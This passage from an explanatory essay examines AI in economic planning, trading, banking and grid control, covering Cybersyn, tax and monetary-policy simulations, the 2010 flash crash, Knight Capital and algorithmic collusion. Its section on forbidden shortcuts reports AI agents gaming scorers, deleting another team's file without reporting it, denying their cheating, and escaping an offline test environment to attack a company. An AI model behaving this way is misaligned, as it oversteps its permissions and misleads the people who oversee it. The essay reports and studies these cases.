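Even with perfect information, somebody has to set v, the value of each product. Kantorovich avoided setting these values by maximising output of a fixed mix of goods, such as three nappies for every towel, but somebody still has to choose the mix. Citizens could vote on the broad outline of a plan, but planners would still have to fill in millions of details, and Shalizi argues that those details depend on values just as much as the outline does. He adds that a dictator would be no better off, because one person has no real preferences about most goods.

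An AI system might fill in the details by interviewing every citizen and estimating what each would choose. It would still need a rule for weighing one person's insulin against another's holiday, and more data would not supply that rule, just as it would not for the climate controllers. Markets weight each person's wants by how much money they can spend, which Shalizi considers indefensible when incomes are very unequal. Choosing goals is therefore a problem for any economic system, but a single planner would have to settle it openly and all at once.

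Planning is easier when the plan covers less. A company can plan for profit, and Shalizi counts central banks as planners because they set certain prices. Most real attempts to steer economies by computer have been similarly limited.

### Chile's control room

In 1971 the socialist government of Salvador Allende asked Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in Wiener's field of cybernetics, to help it run the companies it was nationalising. The project, Cybersyn, had one mainframe computer. Factories telexed a small set of figures, such as stocks of raw materials and the number of absent workers. A program compared each figure with its recent pattern and warned the factory if something looked wrong. If the factory hadn't fixed the problem within an agreed time, the warning went up to the next level of management.

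Beer wanted factories to solve most problems themselves, which fits Hayek's point about local knowledge surprisingly well. Cybersyn was never a central planner, and it moved nothing by itself. Its figures often arrived late, and by spring 1973 the project had connected only about a quarter of the nationalised companies, some of them only partly.

The telex network proved more useful than the forecasts. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used it to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and to direct the trucks still running. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could judge whether the whole system improved production.

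### Learning a tax schedule

In the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce presented in 2020 and published in full in 2022, one AI system set taxes for others. Simulated workers moved around a small grid, gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. Some earned more per house than others. A planner set the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each tax year, and the simulation shared the revenue out equally. Both the workers and the planner learned by reinforcement learning, so whenever the planner changed the rates the workers changed how much they worked. The planner's objective was

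score = total income × (1 − adjusted Gini coefficient)

where the Gini coefficient measures inequality and the adjustment makes the bracket zero when one person has everything. The learned taxes scored 16 percent higher than a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which sets rates from the spread of incomes and from how much people's earnings fall when taxes rise. They did so even though the workers had found a way to cut their tax bills, by alternating between years of high and low income.

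For two people, incomes of 30 and 10 get the same score as incomes of 10 and 10, although one person is much richer and nobody is worse off. The main experiments had only four workers and no firms, banks, children or foreign countries. In games with people recruited online, the learned taxes scored about as well as the Saez formula, so the 16 percent advantage did not appear with human players.

The later *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, used language models to play up to 100 workers with different occupations and backgrounds, and another language model to propose tax rates. The proposed rates also beat the Saez formula on total welfare in the simulation. A language model may plausibly describe how a nurse would react to a tax rise, but nobody has shown that it predicts how much real nurses would cut their hours.

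### Interest rates and public tenders

Monetary policy looks easier to automate, since a central bank mainly sets one number and its objective is often written into law. In 2021 Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer trained a controller to set American interest rates in a neural network model of the economy from 1987 to 2007. It reduced the central bank's loss by over 43 percent, where loss measures how far inflation and output were from their targets. They assumed that the economy would have responded to the new policy as it had to the old one. The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that this assumption is often false, because people change their plans when they learn that the policy has changed.

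In 2025, Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair had language models play the members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Political pressure made the simulated members disagree more. Such a simulation might help a central bank rehearse a difficult meeting. Human committees still set interest rates and use AI mainly to forecast and sort through data.

Albania has made the boldest claim to have delegated government work to an AI system. The government launched Diella in January 2025 as a chatbot to guide people through its online services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister that would help fight corruption in public spending, and an avatar in traditional dress addressed parliament, as Fortune (2025) reported. Rama promised tenders that would be "100% incorruptible", according to Shehu (2026) in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*.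 But legal authority stayed with Rama himself, under a decree quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that makes him responsible for the virtual ministry.

In February 2026 Diella was still technically a chatbot, and Shehu quotes an IT expert who saw no public evidence that it made its own decisions. By August the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Prosecutors meanwhile accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders for kickbacks. The case shows that AI is limited as a tool against corruption, because even software that cannot take a bribe depends on officials who decide what data it receives, which bidders it sees and whether anybody follows its advice.

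In November 2026, the prime minister announced that everything in procurement goes through Diella (Abc News, *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama*, 2026). A second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. But "through Diella" could mean anything from help with forms to choosing the winning bid, and 24 Orë's *Rama* still describes procurement run entirely by AI as a goal.

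Brazil's federal audit court has for years used AI in a more limited role than the one Rama promised. Its software, Alice, reads newly published tenders and alerts auditors to suspicious ones, and the auditors decide what to do. An outside body can check each alert against the tender.

### Many agents instead of one planner

AI could run an economy without a central AI planner. Companies could each hand their purchasing, pricing and hiring to AI agents, and households could let agents shop for them, until agents made most economic decisions while still trading at market prices. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting some American users buy goods inside ChatGPT, though users still had to confirm each purchase.

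This version is closer because it avoids most of the obstacles to planning. No parliament has to hand over authority, since a company can already delegate its own decisions. Each agent has a narrow objective, such as its owner's profit, and works with data its owner already holds. It also needs less computation. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell showing that trade between pairs can approach stable prices in a time that grows as n², compared with n^3.5 for a central plan. With n at 12 million goods, the second figure is about 40 billion times the first. The result of pairwise trade depends on who trades with whom first, and nobody chooses it as a whole.

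Agents may also trade badly. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built a simulated market, Magentic Marketplace, where some AI agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. Newer models may do this less. If they don't, sellers would have more reason to invest in speed than in quality, and prices would carry less of the information that Hayek valued.

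In 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed that governments and companies deliberately design markets for AI agents and limit how far disturbances in them can spread into the human economy. Agents that set prices could also learn to keep them high together, and people could lose economic leverage as firms need fewer workers.

Governments could still try to steer such an economy with taxes and interest rates. But officials have learned how strongly these tools work by observing decades of human behaviour, and a household may take months to react to a higher rate. If agents moved the same money within an hour, a change that used to calm the economy could act like the larger adjustment in Lange's price rule and push the economy further off course each time.

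## What happens when AI systems trade in financial markets?

Programs now place most of the orders on large American stock exchanges, without a person approving each one. Stock markets automated trading long before anyone proposed an AI planner or a climate controller, so they offer the longest record of what happens when many fast automatic controllers act on the same system. Nearly all of that record comes from programs that follow fixed rules. Most of the evidence about programs that learn their own trading strategies still comes from simulations.

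### Cheaper trades and better prices

At any moment a share has two prices, the highest that somebody will pay and the lowest that somebody will accept. An investor who buys and immediately sells loses the difference, known as the spread, to market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell all day. Market makers that update their prices slowly need a wide spread to cover their losses when faster traders accept out-of-date offers. A program can update prices within a fraction of a second, so market makers that use one can offer a narrower spread.

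In 2011, the economists Terrence Hendershott, Charles Jones and Albert Menkveld studied the effects of automated trading on the New York Stock Exchange. In 2003 the exchange had automated the publication of its best prices, a few stocks at a time, which helped trading programs. The economists could therefore compare stocks before and after the change with stocks still waiting for it. Automated trading increased after the change. For large companies' shares, the spreads between buying and selling prices narrowed, and quoted prices took in new information faster. The effect on small companies' shares was unclear.

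Prices also guide decisions outside the exchange, such as which companies can raise money to expand. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) cites recent evidence that machine learning makes share prices more informative, because it finds signs of future returns that other methods miss. But part of the race for speed is wasteful. In a 2022 study of London Stock Exchange records, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill found programs racing to take the same outdated offer, often winning by millionths of a second. They estimated that ending these races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent.

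### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The trading programs involved followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI. That September, staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), released their findings on the crash, which are part of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The crash began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large companies.

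1. By 2:30 p.m., worries about Greek government debt had already lowered the Dow Jones index by about 2.5 percent. Waiting offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.
2. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. Its program aimed to supply 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
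3. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs hold contracts very briefly, bought many of them. At 2:41 they started selling, and the price fell 3 percent in about four minutes.
4. These firms then traded mostly with each other. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster.
5. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.
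6. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds because further sales would have caused too large a jump. Buyers came back and the price began to rise.

The fund's program used trading volume to estimate how much the market could absorb, which is reasonable in normal conditions. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells about 9,000 in the next. But if traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, it sells about 18,000, although no new buyer has appeared. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the program met its objective exactly. It finished selling in 20 minutes in May, whereas earlier that year the company had needed more than five hours to sell a similar amount using a method that took price and time into account.

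Individual shares had a separate crisis after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many market makers' systems had stopped automatically so that staff could check whether the strange prices were real. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some orders to sell were then matched with placeholder offers to buy at a cent, which market makers had posted only because the rules required them to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

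How much each trader contributed is still disputed. The exchange that runs the E-mini market pointed out that the fund's sales were a small part of the day's volume. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year. High-frequency traders seem to have followed the same strategy as on the days before, so the market could break down without any program malfunctioning.

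### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost a huge sum on 1 August 2012 through a more ordinary software fault, which did not involve modern AI either. Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It was supposed to keep count and stop once it had bought or sold the full amount.

In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers. According to Feldman's legal case brief, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician missed one server and nobody checked. That server still held a function Knight no longer used. Years earlier, engineers had moved the part that counted completed orders, and they never tested whether the function still worked. When the market opened, certain customer orders activated the function, which kept sending orders because it had no working count of those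 already completed.

While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the SEC's order against Knight. Staff had no plan for such an emergency. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old function too. After 45 minutes Knight had several billion dollars' worth of shares it did not want, and the SEC reported that it eventually lost more than $460 million.

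Starting before the market opened, the router sent staff 97 emails about an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight survived only because investors rescued it within days, and a rival then took it over. The wider market kept working because the firms on the other side of Knight's trades were willing to sell at high prices and buy at low ones. In the flash crash, by contrast, each program's sales changed what the other programs did next.

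### How much trading do AI agents do now?

AI agents could repeat either kind of failure, but few of them trade without supervision yet. In October 2026, the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator published a survey of how firms use agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80 percent of those who answered the full survey had agents that support human decisions, 46 percent had agents that can act within set restrictions, and only 2 percent had given agents broad autonomy. These figures cover all financial work, so the share of firms with autonomous trading agents could be even smaller.

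In trading, firms mostly limit autonomous AI to lower-risk tasks such as research, but this could change quickly, according to *Agents of change*, a June speech by the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability (Breeden, 2026). A firm that already trades automatically is connected to the exchange, so it only has to replace the rule that chooses the orders.

### Collusion without instructions

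Two companies that agree to keep prices high break the law almost everywhere. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs can reach a similar result without any agreement. They simulated two firms with similar products. Each firm's program chose among 15 prices, knew only the prices of the previous round, and used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Such a program keeps a table with a value, Q, for every action in every situation. After each round it corrects one entry:

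new Q = (1 − a) × old Q + a × (profit this round + d × best Q in the new situation)

Here a is the weight on new experience, and d is the weight on future profit. The program tries many actions at random early on, but later it nearly always picks the action with the highest Q.

The programs ended up with profits 70 to 90 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own price in response, and over the next few rounds both went back to charging high prices. The programs learned this punishment without being programmed to use it, but learning took hundreds of thousands of rounds. Adding competitors weakened the effect. In one series of tests, profits fell from 85 percent of the way to the monopoly level with two firms to 56 percent with four.

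There is some evidence of the same effect outside the laboratory. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in 2024 that in German places with two or three petrol stations, profit margins rose only if all the stations had adopted pricing software.

Collusion takes a different form in a financial market, where informed traders can raise their profits by each trading less. Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at 100 is worth 110, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If they compete, each does best to buy 3.3 units, which raises the price to 106.7 and earns each of them 11.1. As a cartel, they would buy only 2.5 units each, the price would rise only to 105, and each would earn 12.5. Either could cheat by buying 3.75 units and earn 14.1, but if that led to even two rounds of competition, the cheater would lose more than it had gained.

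*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether AI speculators would learn to limit their trading. In the simulated market, some traders buy and sell at random, a market maker sets the price, and long-term investors ignore news. The speculators learn about changes in the asset's value and use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, to decide how much to trade. They earned more than they would have by competing with each other, "without agreement, communication, or intent".

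In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) describes two ways that AI trading programs learned to trade cautiously, depending on how much random trading there was. When there was little, the price revealed whether somebody had traded too aggressively. The programs learned to trade cautiously while the price stayed within a threshold and aggressively once it went beyond. The threat of aggressive trading kept them all cautious.

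With a lot of random trading, the price is a poor guide to what the other speculators did, so this threat fails. The programs colluded instead through a flaw in how they learn. When a large order loses heavily by bad luck, the program can give large orders a low Q and stop placing them, so it never corrects the Q, even though large orders are profitable on average. Good luck does not cause the opposite error, because the program repeats the order and soon corrects the Q. Over time the programs discard too many aggressive strategies. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". At medium levels of random trading, neither mechanism worked and the speculators did not collude.

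Both mechanisms made the market less liquid, meaning investors found it harder to trade without moving the price. Prices also reflected less of what the speculators knew, as in the example, where the cartel leaves the price at 105 instead of 106.7. Collusion would therefore undo some of the benefits of automated trading.

Goldstein considers the results quite credible for real markets, because AI agents do not know whether they are in an experiment. That is true of a Q-learning table, but Breeden notes evidence that some newer models behave differently in tests. For the results to carry over, the simulated market also has to resemble a real one. On an exchange, many firms use different methods, high profits attract new competitors, and conditions may change long before a simple program has finished learning. Language models may need less practice. In simulations that Sara Fish and colleagues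 published in 2024, pricing agents built on language models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level.

If AI traders do collude, regulators will have difficulty stopping them under present law. Goldstein explains that regulators have looked for communication or intent because they assume people can hardly sustain a cartel without it. For learning programs, they would have to look at the outcome instead, and then decide what a firm whose program colluded should have done differently.

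### Speculators that plan ahead

The programs in those experiments only react to past results. In October, Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) presented later work in which the same three economists gave AI speculators a planning module that anticipates how today's trades will affect tomorrow's market. The simulated market also included trend followers, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls.

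The planning speculators learned to create bubbles. When good news raised an asset's value, they all bought heavily and pushed the price above that value. Trend followers saw the rise and bought too. The speculators then sold to them at the inflated price, and the price fell back to the asset's value. They could also do the reverse and drive a price too low.

Such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion, according to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026). Once a large bubble exists, each speculator has a reason to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a speculator that abandoned the scheme. When trend following was strong, the programs settled on a more complicated set of price triggers that got around both problems, again without communicating.

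Human traders have run "pump and dump" schemes for centuries, but most require someone to recruit accomplices or spread false rumours, which leaves evidence. The AI speculators ran theirs through trades alone. Other investors could still make such schemes less profitable by betting against an inflated price. The simulated market includes such investors but limits how much they can trade. Real investors face limits too, since they can run out of money before a bubble bursts. How large a bubble AI speculators could build in a real market will depend on how much money other investors can bet against it.

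### Selling together

Traders can also cause a crash without gaining from it, by reacting to the same news in the same way. Suppose that whenever a price falls by 1 percent, automated traders sell enough to push it down by another r percent. The second fall causes a third, and so on:

total fall = first fall / (1 − r)

Suppose each 1 percent fall in price triggers automatic selling that lowers the price by a further r percent. If r is 0.4, an initial 3 percent fall grows to 5 percent. If r is 0.8, it grows to 15 percent. The value of r rises with the share of money that reacts automatically and with how alike the reactions are, so doubling the use of similar models can triple the size of a crash. If traders use different models, some buy while others sell, and r stays small.

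Large losses have occurred when funds traded by similar methods, even methods simpler than AI. In 1987 many pension funds used portfolio insurance, a rule that sold futures as share prices fell, and it contributed to a 22.6 percent drop in the Dow on 19 October. In August 2007 several hedge funds that picked shares with similar statistical models suffered large losses within three days, while the overall market moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one fund had probably sold in a hurry, which hurt funds with the same holdings and made them sell as well.

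AI could make traders behave more alike, since a few companies build the most capable models. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said on 16 November 2026 that traders who use a small group of models trained on overlapping data could respond alike to new information, and that a flaw or a manipulated input could affect them all (EconoTimes, *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*, 2026). He also said that firms did not yet use generative AI widely for autonomous trading.

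AI traders may be less prone to panic than people. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve had language models repeat a laboratory experiment on herding. The models relied more on their own information and copied other traders less than human participants had. But they could be led to follow the crowd by instructions that stressed maximum profit, which is roughly what an investment firm would ask for. The type of AI also matters. In simulated runs on an investment fund, Q-learning programs withdrew their money too readily when the fund might default, while language models disagreed with each other about what would happen.

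According to Breeden, the Bank of England is now working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, a body owned by central banks, to test in simulated markets which features of an agent's design cause herding. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had warned about trading agents in a May 2024 speech, covered in Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*. In October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. Hall warned again in November 2026 that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee met a week later and judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions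 was still limited, but called for safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority (Bank of England, *Financial Policy Committee Record*, 2026).

### Rare crises

Jon Danielsson, who directs a research centre on systemic risk at the London School of Economics, expects AI to manage everyday financial risk well but do badly in a crisis. Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) presents his argument that AI suits everyday risk because it finds patterns in large amounts of data quickly, reliably and cheaply. A bank has millions of examples of borrowers who did or didn't repay, so a model trained on them can estimate the risk of the next loan well.

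AI systems have far fewer examples of systemic crises to learn from. According to Danielsson, a typical rich country has one about every 43 years, so even a long record contains only a few. Each also starts differently, because banks and regulators guard against the cause of the last one. A model trained on calm years may predict that calm will always continue. In a crisis, the best choice also depends on what everybody else does. If other banks keep lending, a bank does well to keep lending too, but if they are about to stop, it should stop first. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *AI Financial Crises*, worry that AI would make that choice very fast, so a crisis that once took days could be over within hours or minutes.

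People do poorly in crises too, and few bankers in 2008 had lived through anything comparable. Language models are trained on accounts of the crises of 1929, 1987 and 2008, and could recognise a familiar weakness, such as too much borrowing, in an unfamiliar market. This makes Danielsson's argument weaker for such models than for networks trained only on prices. But those accounts don't cover a crisis in which most of the other traders are AI agents, so models would have little basis for predicting the behaviour that matters most.

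### Faster bank runs

A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps only part ready for withdrawals. If too many depositors want their money at once, the bank has to sell assets at a loss, which gives the remaining depositors a good reason to leave. Technology has already made bank runs faster. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, on 9 March 2023. By the next morning, when regulators closed the bank, customers had asked for another $100 billion.

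Those customers still had to hear the news, decide and log in. Barr warned that AI agents might notice signs of strain at a bank and move deposits automatically, leaving banks and regulators less time to respond. A weak bank could fail even if every agent did its job correctly, because thousands of them could move their owners' savings out within minutes.

AI agents could also drain a healthy bank by constantly moving savers' deposits to wherever interest rates are better. Savers would earn more, since many now leave money in accounts that pay almost nothing. Banks would lose a cheap, stable source of funds for long-term loans, and would have to pay more for deposits or keep more cash.

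Deposit insurance should slow a run by agents as it does a run by people. American depositors are covered up to $250,000 at each bank, and an agent that takes this into account has no reason to move insured money. Agents could also prevent some runs by spreading large balances over several banks in advance. But most deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the limit, and companies with large balances are likely to be among the first to use such agents.

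According to Barr, major banks have found AI agents trying to act in customers' accounts without proof that the customer had authorised them. Business Quarter reports that some banks have restricted access by outside agents, and it is still unsettled who should pay when an agent makes a harmful transaction.

### Circuit breakers and kill switches

After the flash crash, the SEC worked with exchanges on a rule to pause trading in a single stock after a large price move. Under the version now in force, a large company's shares can normally trade only within 5 percent of their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that range for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Such rules are called circuit breakers, and others cover the whole American stock market. A fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops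 it for another 15, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

A pause in trading breaks the loop in which each sale causes the next, and gives buyers time to check whether the low price is justified. In 2010, a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in E-mini futures. American exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and reopened each time.

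In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 percent. On the rule's fourth day, the market hit both limits and closed after less than half an hour, and the government suspended the rule that evening. Traders who saw the limit coming had probably hurried to sell before trading stopped. AI agents that plan ahead could do this more consistently than people, especially if the limits are as close together as China's were.

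Circuit breakers can pause trading without anyone understanding the traders, so they suit AI agents whose strategies nobody can read. But a pause works only if somebody judges the market differently afterward. If most agents share a model, they may all reach the same conclusion again and resume selling. The pause then helps mainly by giving people time to change the agents' instructions or to buy. Slow harm such as collusion never triggers a circuit breaker. Banks also have no circuit breaker for deposits, and halting withdrawals would leave customers unable to pay their bills.

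Breeden suggests that markets may need something stronger, such as a kill switch that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. A switch at a single firm would have prevented most of Knight's losses. Using one on many firms at once is riskier, because the faulty agents may also be the main buyers. Switching them off would then repeat what happened to individual shares in 2010, when market makers' systems stopped together and left offers to buy at a cent.

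Breeden also thinks it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes. According to Seers (2026), Breeden's speech signalled a possible shift at the Bank of England, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Breeden said those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that regulators may need more sophisticated ones for governance and accountability.

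## What new weaknesses does handing over control create?

In the flash crash of 2010, the mutual fund's selling program followed its instructions exactly, and so did most of the programs trading against it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) point out in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that a system of AIs might similarly become dangerous even if each one works as its developers trained it to. They borrow a method from safety engineering that treats an accident as a loss of control, which can happen without any part breaking. For example, the controller may have the wrong objective or a wrong picture of the equipment, or its commands may arrive too late.

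People and simple relays have these problems too, but AI systems can make them worse because they find solutions nobody expected, learn from records that contain few emergencies, and often run as copies of one model in many places. Attackers can also mislead AI systems in ways that don't work on a relay.

### A cheap way to run a grid

A grid keeps some power stations below full output so that they can make up for a sudden loss elsewhere. A grid that holds 2 gigawatts in reserve at $10 per megawatt per hour spends about $175 million a year. If a large failure that would cause a $5 billion blackout without the reserve happens about once in ten years, the reserve saves an average of $500 million a year, nearly three times its cost.

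An AI system that decides how much each station produces, with low operating cost as its only objective, will run the reserve down, because the $175 million counts in its objective and the blackout doesn't. Adding blackout damage to the objective helps only if the system encounters blackouts during training. A single year of records has about a 90 percent chance of containing no large failure, in which case the reserve would look like waste. After the system took over, costs would fall and probably nothing would go wrong for several years, so its owners would think it was working well.

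Grid operators set fixed rules for reserve power, such as requiring enough to cover the loss of the largest station. An optimiser then looks for the cheapest capacity that counts as reserve, such as a plant that can't deliver more power because its line is already full, or a battery with ten minutes of charge left. People exploit rules in the same way. In 2000 and 2001, traders at the energy company Enron collected payments in California for relieving congestion that their own false schedules had created. An AI system could find such loopholes without intending to deceive anyone, and could try far more of them in a day than people can.

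### Agents that take forbidden shortcuts

AI agents have more ways to cut corners than a dispatch program, because they can use any tool they have access to. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

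The cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1 percent. The figures are imprecise because there were so few scenarios (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent), but the gap between the best and worst models is too wide for that to explain. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers.

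Even at a cheating rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that handled 500 requests a day, about as many as California's grid operator receives for generator outages, would cheat on four of them. At 62.8 percent, it would cheat on 314. The real numbers could be much lower, because the scenarios are not grid operations and may offer more opportunities to cheat than routine work does.

Cheating can also be hard to catch. In July 2026, CyberScoop reported on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which models did not acknowledge that they were cheating. When a user challenged them, they called the cheating wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected that the cause was how developers train them. Gray Swan's results fit this explanation, since some of the newest and strongest models it tested are among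 those that cheat least. Developers can apparently do a lot to reduce cheating, and a utility can do a lot by choosing its model carefully.

Agents have also broken rules with real consequences. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. That is a small number given how many people now use agents, but the catalogue can include only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

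### Emergencies are missing from the data

A model's average accuracy is almost no guide to how it will perform in an emergency, because emergencies make up so little of the data. A control room that stores readings every five minutes collects about 1.05 million sets in ten years, and a four-day emergency accounts for 1,152 of those, or 0.1 percent. A model could be wrong about every one of the emergency readings and still be right 99.9 percent of the time.

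The relationships a model has learned can also reverse. On an ordinary cold day in Texas, people use more electricity and gas-fired power stations produce more. In February 2021, severe cold froze gas wells and power stations. About half of the state's generating capacity was offline at the worst point, and more than 200 people died. A model trained only on milder winters would have learned that colder weather brings more power from gas, and would have forecast plenty of supply as the stations failed.

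Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that infrastructure will always produce such surprises, even with better AI. In a situation unlike its training data, an AI system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Sharma and Pursiainen would leave strategic decisions in a crisis to people, but accept full automation where humans are physically too slow, such as in stopping a cascading failure on the power grid, provided the system has safe limits and a fallback.

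They also concede that people do worse in a crisis. Under stress, people pay attention to fewer things, tolerate less complexity and make more mistakes. Texas also supports this side of the argument, because its failures were human. The planners' worst case for that winter assumed far fewer broken power stations than there turned out to be. After a similar freeze in 2011, owners had been advised to protect their plants against cold, but many had not.

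A human operator may see one such freeze in a career, while an AI controller can practise on thousands of simulated ones. But if the simulator's designers assume that power stations fail independently of one another, half of them will almost never fail in the same simulated week, as happened in the real freeze. The controller could then practise on thousands of emergencies without encountering one like it.

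### Ten operators, one model

Independence matters just as much for the AI systems themselves. A common-cause failure is the failure of many separate systems at once because they share a component, supplier or flaw. Imagine ten grid operators, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k operators fail in the same year is

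C(10, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(10 − k)

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k operators out of ten. For k = 5 there are 252 ways, and the chance is 252 × 0.01^5 × 0.99^5, or about 2.4 in 100 million. Six or more failures add almost nothing to this.

If all ten operators instead use the same AI model, and a flaw in it accounts for half of each operator's risk, each still has a 1 percent chance of failing. But there is now a 0.5 percent chance that the flaw causes all ten to fail together.

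| In any one year | Independent operators | Half the risk from a shared model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of failures | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Chance of five or more failures | 2.4 in 100 million | 0.5%, or 1 in 200 |

The chance of a disaster across most of the sector has risen about 200,000-fold, but a regulator who examined the operators one at a time would see no change. Years without any failure would even become more common, because failures now happen in groups.

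Half is a high share, chosen to simplify the arithmetic. Engineers usually assume a few percent for duplicate equipment, such as a pump and its backup. Even if the model accounted for only 1 percent of each operator's risk, all ten would fail together in one year out of 10,000, about 4,000 times as often as five out of ten independent operators would.

The calculation holds each operator's own risk constant, but a good model might reduce it. If sharing the model cut that risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, there would be a tenth as many failures overall, and the chance of all ten failing together would be 0.05 percent. Whether that is better overall depends on how much worse ten failures on one day are than ten failures years apart. For power grids they are probably much worse. After a storm, utilities borrow repair crews and spare transformers from their neighbours, and a grid that is short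 of power imports it. Neighbours can't provide that help if they all fail on the same day.

Copies of a model that receive similar inputs will tend to make the same mistake, just as traders with similar models could all sell at once. Human operators can also share errors, because they learn from the same manuals and their planners make the same assumptions, but tired dispatchers rarely make the same slip at the same time.

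### The CrowdStrike outage

The clearest recent example of a common-cause failure came from a faulty software update, not an AI mistake. Thousands of organisations use software from the American company CrowdStrike to detect intruders on their Windows computers. The update, which CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July 2024, made the software check a 21st input when only 20 existed. The software read past the end of its data and crashed Windows, often again at every restart.

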